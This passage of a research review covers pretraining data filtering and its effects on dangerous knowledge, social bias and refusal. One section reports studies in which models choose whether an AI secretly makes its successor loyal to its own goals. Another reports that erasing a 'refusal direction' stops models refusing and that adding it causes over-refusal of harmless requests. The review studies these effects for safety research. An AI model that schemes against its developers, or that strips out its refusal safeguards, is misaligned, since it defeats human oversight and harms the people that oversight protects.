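The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford's experiment with medical text as further evidence that filtering takes far more fine-tuning to undo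 than post-training safeguards do.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood fine-tuning and such a passage together.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and drew on a larger pool of documents to keep the number of training examples the same. Accuracy on questions from WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure it from the 25% that guessing would give:

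(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

The absolute drop is therefore under three points, and the model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with. There was no significant loss in general knowledge, coding or prose. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, they did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

Their experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a filter without training a model on the filtered text. They tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model, and the most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt describing what to flag. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone worked better. They suspect that real web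 documents differ too much from the artificial ones used to test the classifiers.

### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked well for biology, but Li and colleagues, and Maini and colleagues in *Safety Pretraining*, had found that training on harmful text could make a finished model safer. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove a precise scientific fact by removing the few documents that contain it, whereas a model can pick up a tendency, such as toxicity or trying to comply with harmful requests, from ordinary text. A model may also need to see bad examples to learn what to avoid.

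Filtering does affect a model's tendencies, since Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter halved the toxic generation score on C4. The hypothesis therefore makes more sense as a claim about how complete and lasting that effect is. If the hypothesis is right, some of the tendency should remain even after very strict filtering, and ordinary fine-tuning should be able to bring more of it back.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, both of which had already learned to follow instructions. One had been trained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, using 3,900 examples for about 1,200 steps. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying.

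This supports the hypothesis, but the models were a quarter the size of those in the biology experiment and had different post-training, so the type of behaviour was not the only difference. The biology filter also failed when the prompt supplied the missing information, so the weakness to examples in the prompt is not specific to tendencies.

Evidence from image generators fits both predictions. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), 16.6% of the output was unsafe from models trained from scratch on synthetic images that had passed an automatic safety check. Requiring four different checks to agree lowered this only to 13.6%. Fine-tuning on only safe images then raised the unsafe rate in every condition, whereas harmless fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered biology models. Image generators are an imperfect comparison, though, because they process prompts with a separately trained text encoder, which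 may introduce associations that the image filter did not remove.

Sam and colleagues found that, with ordinary sampling, a base model trained only on safe text was more likely to continue harmful prompts than models also trained on explanations of harm and on refusals. They did not include a model trained on ordinary unfiltered text, so the comparison shows that the added material helped, but not whether filtering itself did harm.

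IF-Guide acts during pretraining, mainly by penalizing the model for predicting toxic tokens rather than by keeping them out of the corpus. Coalson and colleagues report up to three times less toxicity than with existing methods such as preference training, but this is weak evidence that removing harmful text makes a model safer.

Other researchers expect filtering to work on some tendencies too. Rathi and Radford think their results probably extend to misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers on how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work, which might make a model less able and less inclined to do either.

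### Text about misbehaving AI

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that turn against people, and a model trained on them might learn that AI systems behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they replaced text that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the data, with other documents from the same corpus. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either badly or well.

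They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor must choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the system's own. The artificial documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the scenarios. They held out the other 1,503 and wrote no documents for them.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. All the models had the same post-training, and the prompts in both stages told the model that it was an AI.

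| Change to pretraining text | Base: main questions | Base: held-out | Finished: main questions | Finished: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Bad AI added near the end | 67.2 | 59.8 | 46.8 | 41.3 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
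| Filtered, with good AI added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 8.8 |

Filtering lowered the rate by about 14 points in the base model, and the filtered model's rate was still almost 10 points lower after post-training. The improvement was larger on the held-out questions. These results count against a simple rule that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies.

Experiments with text about badly behaved AI partly replicated the 4chan result. When such text appeared throughout pretraining, the base model made more misaligned choices, but the finished model made fewer than its filtered counterpart. Tice and colleagues suggest, following Li and colleagues, that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. But adding a smaller amount of the same text only in the last 9% of pretraining made the finished model worse than adding none.

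Another reason to be cautious about this result is that misaligned choices in the model exposed throughout had already fallen sharply near the start of that last stage, before any post-training, although the share of text about badly behaved AI had not changed. The researchers have no clear explanation for the drop. It could be chance, since they could afford only one training run for each corpus.

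Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Once the good examples were in the corpus, filtering made little further difference to the finished model. Adding them also reduced general ability somewhat. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%, while filtering alone lowered it to 48%.

The test may exaggerate these effects. Models have to choose which of two written actions an AI system would take, and the artificial documents describe AI systems making very similar choices. Stories that put kind AI characters in old novels or fictional adventures worked much less well. The models may therefore have learned the expected answer to a familiar type of question without becoming less likely to deceive in a real task.

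This also makes knowledge harder to separate from tendencies. A model's behaviour as an assistant may depend partly on what it has learned about how AI systems act, and much of the text it learns this from can be found with a list of AI-related terms. Hostility towards people appears in every kind of writing and is much harder to isolate with a list. That could explain why the effect of filtering lasted through post-training here but seems less dependable for toxicity.

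Filtering out text about AI also raised the base models' scores for undesirable traits such as narcissism on a personality test, probably because the models had learned little about how an AI system should answer and their answers were therefore closer to random. The benefits of adding good examples survived further training on harmless data, but adding them did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general.

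In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept harmful documents in the training data and added comments to them. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, 5.5% of which came from harmful documents. One model was trained in the ordinary way. Another received the harmful documents as input but was not trained to predict them. For the other models, the researchers inserted first-person comments into the harmful documents and into an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged about 53 tokens and judged the text against a written set of values.

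After the same post-training, all the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks better than both the ordinary and the filtered model. On moral dilemmas that the comments were not written to address, models trained with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky action less often, but adding comments only at the end gave no improvement. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding good examples late gave most of the benefit, perhaps because those examples were more like the test questions.

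The advantage of starting early also grew with scale, from about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points for the larger one. These gains shrank when Minder and colleagues used ordinary example answers in post-training, instead of answers written in the same first-person style as the comments.

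## Does removing sources or filtering text reduce social bias?

Removing text can reduce social bias, but the clearest reductions come from experiments that targeted particular articles or words rather than leaving out a whole source. Toxicity filters can make a model's output less stereotyped, but several common ones remove text about women at a higher rate than text about men.

The question is hard to answer partly because "social bias" covers different outcomes. A model can produce stereotypes, for example by preferring "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. It can be less accurate for some groups than for others, for example by missing more of the abuse aimed at Black people than of the abuse aimed at white people. A filter can also delete so much text about a group that the group becomes underrepresented in the data. The same change to a corpus can improve one of these outcomes and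 worsen another.

### Comparing existing models

Comparing existing models is a way to look for the influence of sources without training new ones. *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance* (Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala, 2023) compared 39 masked language models, which predict missing words anywhere in a sentence instead of the next word. The study described each model by 30 factors, including its size, its tokenizer (the procedure that splits text into tokens) and a yes-or-no variable for each training corpus. It trained a regression model to predict two stereotype scores from these factors. Both scores are the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model prefers the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is neutral.

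The corpora contributed almost nothing to the regression's predictions. On one of the two tests, CrowS-Pairs, size accounted for 30% of the total importance the regression gave to all factors, and the tokenizer for 19%. Web news, pages linked from Reddit and a collection of stories together accounted for 1.3%. Leaving out all information about corpora slightly improved the predictions on this test and slightly worsened them on the other. Given only information about corpora, the regression did about as well as guessing the average score every time.

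Sources may still have an influence. BERT and RoBERTa, which make up much of the sample together with their variants, both trained on the same book collection and on English Wikipedia, so those sources can't explain differences between them. RoBERTa also trained on the news, Reddit-linked pages and stories, but it used a different tokenizer from BERT, so the regression could easily attribute an effect of the extra text to the tokenizer. The importance scores also seem to rest on only the 19 models trained on general English text. Zhou and colleagues say that training models that differ in a single factor would be ideal but is too expensive.

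Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave 14 language models a political questionnaire and found BERT and its relatives more socially conservative than the GPT models. They suspect that this is partly because BERT was trained on books, since web text tends to be more liberal than older books. But the two families also differ in design, and some of the GPT models had gone through preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of books.

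### Training on different news outlets

In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) trained copies of five existing models, each copy on 4,354 articles from a single outlet (the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian*, Reuters, Fox News or Breitbart). Training made one pass through the articles. They call this fine-tuning, but the task was still to predict missing words, so it was closer to a little extra pretraining.

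To find stereotypes, they had the models complete questions such as "Why are parents so ...?" and ranked the answers by

typicality = log [ *P*(word | group named) / *P*(word | group hidden) ].

If "strict" has a probability of 2% when the question names parents and 0.5% when the group is hidden, the ratio is 4, and "strict" counts as typical of parents. A word such as "good", which fits any group, has a ratio near 1 and ranks low.

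After training on the *New Yorker*, RoBERTa associated the police with words such as "cold", "unreliable" and "deadly", whereas after training on Fox News it associated them with "polite", "loyal" and "cautious". Training on Fox News or Breitbart also led it to associate Black women with violence, which training on the other three outlets did not. Such shifts were visible after training on only about 1,000 articles.

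An outlet's politics did not predict its overall effect well. Choenni and colleagues also collected about 2,000 stereotypes from search engines' autocomplete suggestions. Training BERT on Reuters or the *New Yorker* made it reproduce fewer of them, while the other outlets had little effect. Training RoBERTa on either the *Guardian* or Fox News led it to produce words expressing anger, often about the same groups.

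A small amount of text from one outlet can add a stereotype to a model, but removing that text might not remove the stereotype, because the model may learn the same association from other sources. Choenni and colleagues also selected only a few striking examples, and they warn against drawing firm conclusions about the outlets.

Their comparison of the original models suggests that training data is only part of the cause of social bias. They recorded which emotions each model's words expressed about each social group, and found little or no correlation between the smaller and larger versions of the same model, even though both had trained on the same text.

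### Removing individual articles

The most careful test of removal used an older and simpler kind of model. A word embedding represents every word as a point in space, with words that occur in similar contexts close together. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles with a method called GloVe. They then measured how much more closely science words were associated with men than arts words were. For each science or arts word *c*, they calculated

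*g*(*c*) = average cosine between *c* and male words − average cosine between *c* and female words,

and combined these values into a single score:

bias = (average *g* of science words − average *g* of arts words) / standard deviation of *g* over all these words.

A score of zero means no difference, and the *New York Times* embeddings averaged 1.14.

An article's contribution is the score with the article in the corpus minus the score without it, the same subtraction that defines a domain's effect. Retraining 1.4 million times, once without each article, was impossible, so Brunet and colleagues estimated the contributions with influence functions. They treated part of the embedding as fixed so that they could estimate the change in each word's position separately. They then removed the articles with the largest estimated effects, in sets of 100 to 10,000, and trained five new embeddings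 on what remained. They did the same with a small corpus of Wikipedia articles and with a second, harmless association between musical instruments and pleasant words.

Predicted and measured scores matched closely, with an *r*² of at least 0.985 in all four combinations of corpus and test. The experiment also removed random sets of articles as a control, which the Pile ablations lacked. Only two of the 36 random sets changed the bias significantly, compared with 38 of the 40 sets chosen by influence. Removing 1,000 chosen articles, or 0.07% of the *New York Times* corpus, reversed the association between science and men.

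Removing 10,000 of the chosen articles, about 0.7% of the corpus, also reduced bias in word2vec, a different embedding method. Its bias score fell from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss on an analogy test. Counting which words occur together was a much worse way to find such articles. In the Wikipedia corpus, removing ten articles chosen by counting reduced bias by 4%, compared with 40% for ten chosen by influence.

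The articles that raised the bias most included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. These articles were not toxic, so a toxicity filter would leave them in place. One of the articles that lowered the bias most described the gap in pay and recognition between men and women in astronomy. A filter that dropped articles on sensitive subjects such as discrimination might remove it and so strengthen the stereotype.

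The size of the effect is probably due largely to the test, which uses only eight words of each kind. A few articles can shift the position of a rare word, and many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. Brunet and colleagues point out that this makes the score easy to manipulate. A few hundred articles about astronomers could change the score a lot without changing how the embedding represents scientists in general.

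That may be why influence functions worked so much better here than in Coalson and colleagues' first attempt to reduce toxicity by deleting documents. Toxic output can come from thousands of words in any combination, whereas this bias score depends on only 32 words.

*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) uses the same estimates without deleting anything. It adjusts how strongly the embedding links two words based on whether the documents where they appear together raise or lower the bias. The obituaries would stay in the corpus but have less effect on the association between men and science.

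### Changing only the pronouns

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran a well-controlled experiment on modern language models. The Pythia models all trained on the Pile in the same order, and the researchers saved many copies of each model during training. Starting from copies saved 21 billion tokens before the end, they repeated the last 7% of training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also changed the pronouns in the last 21% of training.

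They tested the models on WinoBias, which measures how often a model prefers the pronoun that fits an occupational stereotype, and on the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs. Stereotyping on WinoBias fell at every model size, and the largest model now preferred the pronoun that went against the stereotype. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. The models' ability to predict the last word of a story passage hardly changed.

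The other words and their order stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the pronouns far better than removing a domain could. When Longpre and colleagues removed books, for example, they also removed plots, dialogue and long sentences along with any stereotypes. The result went in the same direction at all four model sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain that direction. However, CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the test caused this.

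The experiment is less informative about how to build an unbiased model. The researchers made the pronouns feminine instead of balancing them, and the reversal in the largest model suggests that this went too far. They also made the change at the end of training, when it may have had an unusually strong effect, so using feminine pronouns throughout pretraining might work differently.

### Partisan text and unequal accuracy

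Feng and colleagues measured how a source affects accuracy for different groups. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. The corpora were similar in size, and the researchers first removed any text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech.

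The extra pretraining changed the model's answers to the political questionnaire, usually in the expected direction. On a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, averaging 1.6 points for Reddit and 0.6 for news. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

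The four partisan models detected hate speech about as well overall as the original RoBERTa. On one version of the test, their F1 scores ranged from 80.2% to 81.8%, compared with 81.2% for the original. The differences were larger for particular targets, as shown below.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Right news | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
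| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues also tested the models on hate speech against Muslims, Jews and Asian people. For these groups and the first four in the table, the models trained on left-leaning text did better than those trained on right-leaning text from the same medium in all 14 comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

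The pattern for Christians, men and white people is less clear. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models tend to be better at detecting hatred of dominant groups, and the results for the news models fit this. But the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text was 2.5 points worse at detecting hatred of men than the model trained on left-leaning Reddit text, and there was no difference for Christians.

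The consistent direction of the 14 comparisons is more convincing than any single number, but the comparisons involve only four partisan models, so they are not independent. Repeated runs changed the overall scores by up to 0.8 points, and scores for single groups would probably vary more, so the smallest gaps mean little.

Even so, the experiment shows a limit of toxicity filters. The researchers had removed potentially hateful text from all four corpora, but the models still differed in which groups they detected abuse against. Removing right-leaning news wouldn't be neutral either, since it would probably make the model worse at detecting hatred of Christians.

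Feng and colleagues suggest combining models with different political leanings. Their combined system had an F1 score of 83.6%, versus 81.8% for the best single model. But they compared it only with single models, and combining several models often improves accuracy regardless of their political leanings.

### How a toxicity filter can add bias

Filtering out toxic text can reduce stereotyping. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, removing toxic sentences from the training data of small models lowered social bias more than removing the same number of harmless ones. This comparison matters because a model can look less biased just by getting worse at language. Among the models Zhou and colleagues studied, those with better scores on a general language benchmark tended to be more stereotyped on one of the two bias tests (correlation 0.38).

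However, filters also remove harmless text, and they remove more of it about some groups than others, as Dodge and colleagues found for text about gay and transgender people in C4. Classifiers can have the same fault as word lists. If a word such as "gay" or "Muslim" often appears in abuse in a collection of online comments, a classifier trained on that collection may treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

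Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had already shown a similar problem in finished models. They tested several methods of making a model's output less toxic, using prompts that were written in African American English or mentioned minority groups. Detoxification made the continuations worse, according to both automatic measures and human judges. Xu and colleagues traced the failures to misleading correlations in toxicity datasets. A pretraining filter with a classifier trained on similar data could make the same mistakes.

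In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on the same five samples of Common Crawl, each containing about 100,000 web pages. They found the people named in the pages and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database built mainly from Wikidata. They divided the people into Western and "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions of these people that each filter removed.

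| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality: similar to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
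| Quality: similar to Reddit-linked pages | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Each of the five filters (two word lists and three toxicity classifiers) removed a larger share of mentions for a group of women than for any group of men. The difference for Perspective is negligible, at about four mentions per sample. The C4 word list and the other two classifiers removed mentions of Western women at roughly two to four times the rate for Western men. Origin had no consistent effect. The C4 word list removed mentions of post-colonial people less often than mentions of Western people of the same gender, while the hate-speech list did the opposite.

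Pornography explains part of the gender gap. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, and the C4 list's most frequent matches included "porn" and "nude". Many developers would want to remove such pages. Other matches were mistakes. The hate-speech list's five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", which appear in many harmless sentences.

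The overall loss was small compared with the imbalance already present on the web. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The C4 word list lowered this only to 21.2%, by a calculation from the published figures. The stricter quality filter deleted a third of the mentions of women but raised their share to 24.7%, because it deleted a larger fraction of the mentions of men.

These figures cover only people with an entry in the database, so they miss private individuals, groups mentioned in general terms and text written in a dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train models on the filtered text. They surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most recent ones describe their filters only vaguely. Outsiders therefore can't repeat this check on the data behind most current models.

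### What people would have kept

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared filters with human judgement. They ran four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned a person, a gender or a region of origin. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that screen what users ask an assistant and what it answers. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and judged whether to remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

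For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape off rough skin to examine a wart, but the students would have kept it as useful health information. They would also have kept a comment on the characters in a story, one of them a drag queen apparently modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. On some subjects, the students gave reasons both for removing text and for keeping it. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as objects, but to keep 22 others because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

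The 88.5% figure is not a general error rate for filters, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be harder than average. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so a student could find a sentence offensive and still keep it. The two students agreed on 85% of their judgements, but after correcting for chance agreement their score was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The result is good evidence that filters remove a lot of text that some readers would keep, but a random sample and a more varied group of readers could give a very different percentage.

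The audit also reports large differences between groups. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. These are not percentages of all sentences that mentioned each group.

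Suppose the word list flags 10 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, A and B. If the other filters flag another 10 per 1,000 about group A but only three about group B, the word list accounts for 10 of the 20 flagged sentences about group A (50%) and 10 of the 13 about group B (77%). These percentages are similar to the published rates for cisgender and transgender people, even though the word list flags both groups equally often. The audit therefore shows that *flagged* text about transgender people is more likely to contain the sexual vocabulary the word list targets, but not how much more often the list removes text about them overall. Dodge and colleagues' analysis of C4 is better evidence of that overall difference.

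The rate can depend more on the filter than on the group. For flagged sentences about Central Americans, it was 99.3% with the word list, 8.1% with the Dolma classifier and 0.4% with HateBERT, which was further trained on abusive Reddit comments. A rate close to 100% may mean that many of these sentences came from similar pages, such as adult websites.

### Where the outcomes move in opposite directions

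Changing the training data can reduce stereotyping by removing references to a group. Biderman and colleagues reduced stereotyping in their models by removing masculine pronouns from the last part of the training text. Doing this to an entire corpus would leave the model with few sentences about men to learn from. Similarly, Brunet and colleagues' method weakened an embedding's association between science and men by deleting obituaries of male scientists, although the deleted articles were accurate.

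Quality filters can increase a group's share of the data while making the data more harmful. The stricter quality filter in Stranisci and Hardmeier's benchmark raised women's share of mentions. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so the proportion of flagged sentences rose by about 26% in relative terms. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that quality filters made models generate more toxic text.

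Filtering toxic text out of training data makes a model's output less toxic, but it also makes the model worse at identifying toxicity. If a model like the one that Longpre and colleagues trained on their most strictly filtered text were used for moderation, it would let through more insults, many of them aimed at minorities. They report the loss in identification only for whole datasets, so it is unclear which groups would be worst affected. Their generation test includes prompts about gender, race and religion, but it measures the toxicity of the model's own text, not its ability to identify toxicity.

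A good score on a stereotype test is also weak evidence about the other outcomes. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that found only a weak correlation between the bias of a language model and the bias of systems built on it for particular tasks. Scores on the two stereotype tests they used had a correlation of only 0.61, even though the tests have a similar design.

A more selective filter might avoid some of these conflicts. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl and then classifies the attitude the text expresses towards each group. A filter built on this method could target hostile passages and leave neutral or friendly mentions alone, even those that contain rude words. It would still miss stereotypes that come from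 many individually harmless facts, such as those in a newspaper archive where most of the astronomers are men.

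## Does pretraining data change what a model refuses?

Pretraining data seems to affect how often a finished model refuses harmful requests, but chance differences between training runs affect it about as much. In the one experiment that removed single sources from a corpus, chance could explain every change in refusal. Adding text that explains harm or shows refusals has had clearer effects.

### Where refusal comes from

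Developers teach refusal mainly in post-training, with example conversations in which an assistant turns down harmful requests. Chang and colleagues used 866,138 fine-tuning examples, 110,800 of them about safety. In one test, they kept the same base models but replaced those safety examples with an equal number from other public collections. The refusal rate on jailbreak prompts, as scored by an automatic judge, rose from 51% to 75%. None of the source removals described below changed refusal nearly as much.

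Inside a finished model, refusal seems to depend on a fairly simple signal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they calculated

**r** = average internal activity on harmful instructions − average internal activity on harmless instructions

at many points in the network, and kept the version of **r** that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least. When they erased this direction from the model's activity, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

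Post-training might create this signal from nothing, or it might attach refusals to a distinction that the base model already makes. In the second case, pretraining data could influence refusal by shaping that distinction. Sam and colleagues trained simple probes on base models that could separate safe from unsafe web pages, so base models do make some distinction of this kind. But recognising harm and refusing may be separate processes, and according to Chang and colleagues, existing studies have not settled whether the structure behind refusal exists before post-training. Chang and colleagues also tried to predict, from measurements of the base models alone, what would be distinctive about each model's refusals after post-training, but the prediction did not meet the thresholds they had set in advance.

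A direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions can also reflect a trivial difference between them, such as punctuation. Chang and colleagues calculated such a direction at the last token of the instruction, in post-trained models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, almost all the variation along the direction depended on which token came last. Of the harmful instructions used to find it, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction probably tracked punctuation more than harm.

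### The same safety training for 75 base models

To separate the effect of data from chance, Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models that Magnusson and colleagues had released with *DataDecide*. The models cover 25 data recipes, with three pretraining seeds for each recipe. Each model has a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 finished models.

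Before the judge labelled a model's 20 answers to a prompt, a simple set of rules discarded incoherent ones, such as answers that repeated themselves or echoed the prompt. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is then

non-refusal rate = coherent answers that are not refusals / all coherent answers.

If one of the 20 answers is garbled and the judge labels 12 of the other 19 as refusals, the non-refusal rate is 7/19, or 37%. The main results average this rate over the 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A non-refusal can be useless or innocent rather than harmful.

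### How much of the difference comes from the data

The average rate varies from model to model for three reasons, and Chang and colleagues treat it as a sum:

rate = overall average + effect of the recipe + effect of the pretraining run + effect of the post-training seed.

They estimate standard deviations of 3.5 percentage points for the recipe, 2.7 for the run and 2.1 for the post-training seed. Variances of independent effects add up, so the recipe's share of the total variance is

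3.5² / (3.5² + 2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 51%.

After correction for the judge's mistakes, the data recipe explains 49% of the variance, the pretraining run 32% and the post-training seed 19%. The data is the largest single influence, but chance differences between pretraining runs and post-training seeds together matter about as much. The recipe's share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70%.

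Much of the recipe's share of the variance comes from one unusual recipe, which keeps only the top 3% of documents in a large web corpus, as ranked by a classifier for educational text. Its models averaged a non-refusal rate of 66.4%, compared with 57.6% for the next highest recipe and 52.8% overall. Based on the published averages, leaving this recipe out would lower the recipe's share of the variance to about 28%, assuming the other two variances stay the same.

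That recipe is also the study's best evidence that pretraining data can change refusal. The same web corpus without the extra filter had a rate of 48.7%, almost 18 points lower, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause is unclear. Selecting so narrowly for educational text probably removes a lot of informal conversation, and seeing such conversation might help a model recognise a hostile request, but nobody has tested this. Across all 25 recipes, models that scored higher on general benchmarks tended to refuse more (the correlation between benchmark scores and non-refusal was −0.41), so general ability may also play a part.

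Most recipes differ by much less than this, and comparing them using a single model from each is unreliable. One model's rate has a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's average, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the error falls to 1.99 points. Chang and colleagues compared one model from each recipe in every pair. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the model with the higher rate came from the recipe with the lower average across all six of its models. This figure was 45%, close to chance, for recipes less than a point apart and under 1% for recipes at least eight points apart.

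Fixing the random seed would not remove this problem. Chang and colleagues retrained one of the base models twice with the same seed, data and data order. Graphics processors add numbers in slightly different orders each time, and the resulting tiny differences grew during training. After post-training, the new models agreed with the original, and with each other, only slightly more than models trained with different seeds did.

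### What the judge misses

WildGuard, the model used to judge the answers, often misclassifies refusals as non-refusals. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers from across the 150 models by hand, without seeing which model had written each answer or how WildGuard had classified it. They labelled 29.7% of the answers as non-refusals, while WildGuard labelled 54.9% that way. WildGuard identified nearly all the real non-refusals but added almost as many false ones. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate across all the models from 52.8% to about 27.8%.

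Comparisons between recipes would be unfair if the judge missed refusals more often with some recipes than with others. This could happen because pretraining can affect how a model words its refusals. Chang and colleagues found no differences in the judge's accuracy between recipes, but with about 16 labelled answers per recipe they could have detected only very large ones. The correction doesn't solve this problem, because it applies the same factors to every recipe.

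People also disagree about what counts as a refusal. For 28 answers, one of the two researchers chose "refusal" and the other chose harmless compliance. The same researcher chose "refusal" in 27 of them.

The choice of judge changes the main result. The table below shows the shares of variance for several measures, without the correction for the judge's mistakes.

| Prompts and measure | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
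|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, WildGuard | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Jailbreaks, a second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Jailbreaks, only answers on which both judges agree | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Plain harmful requests, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

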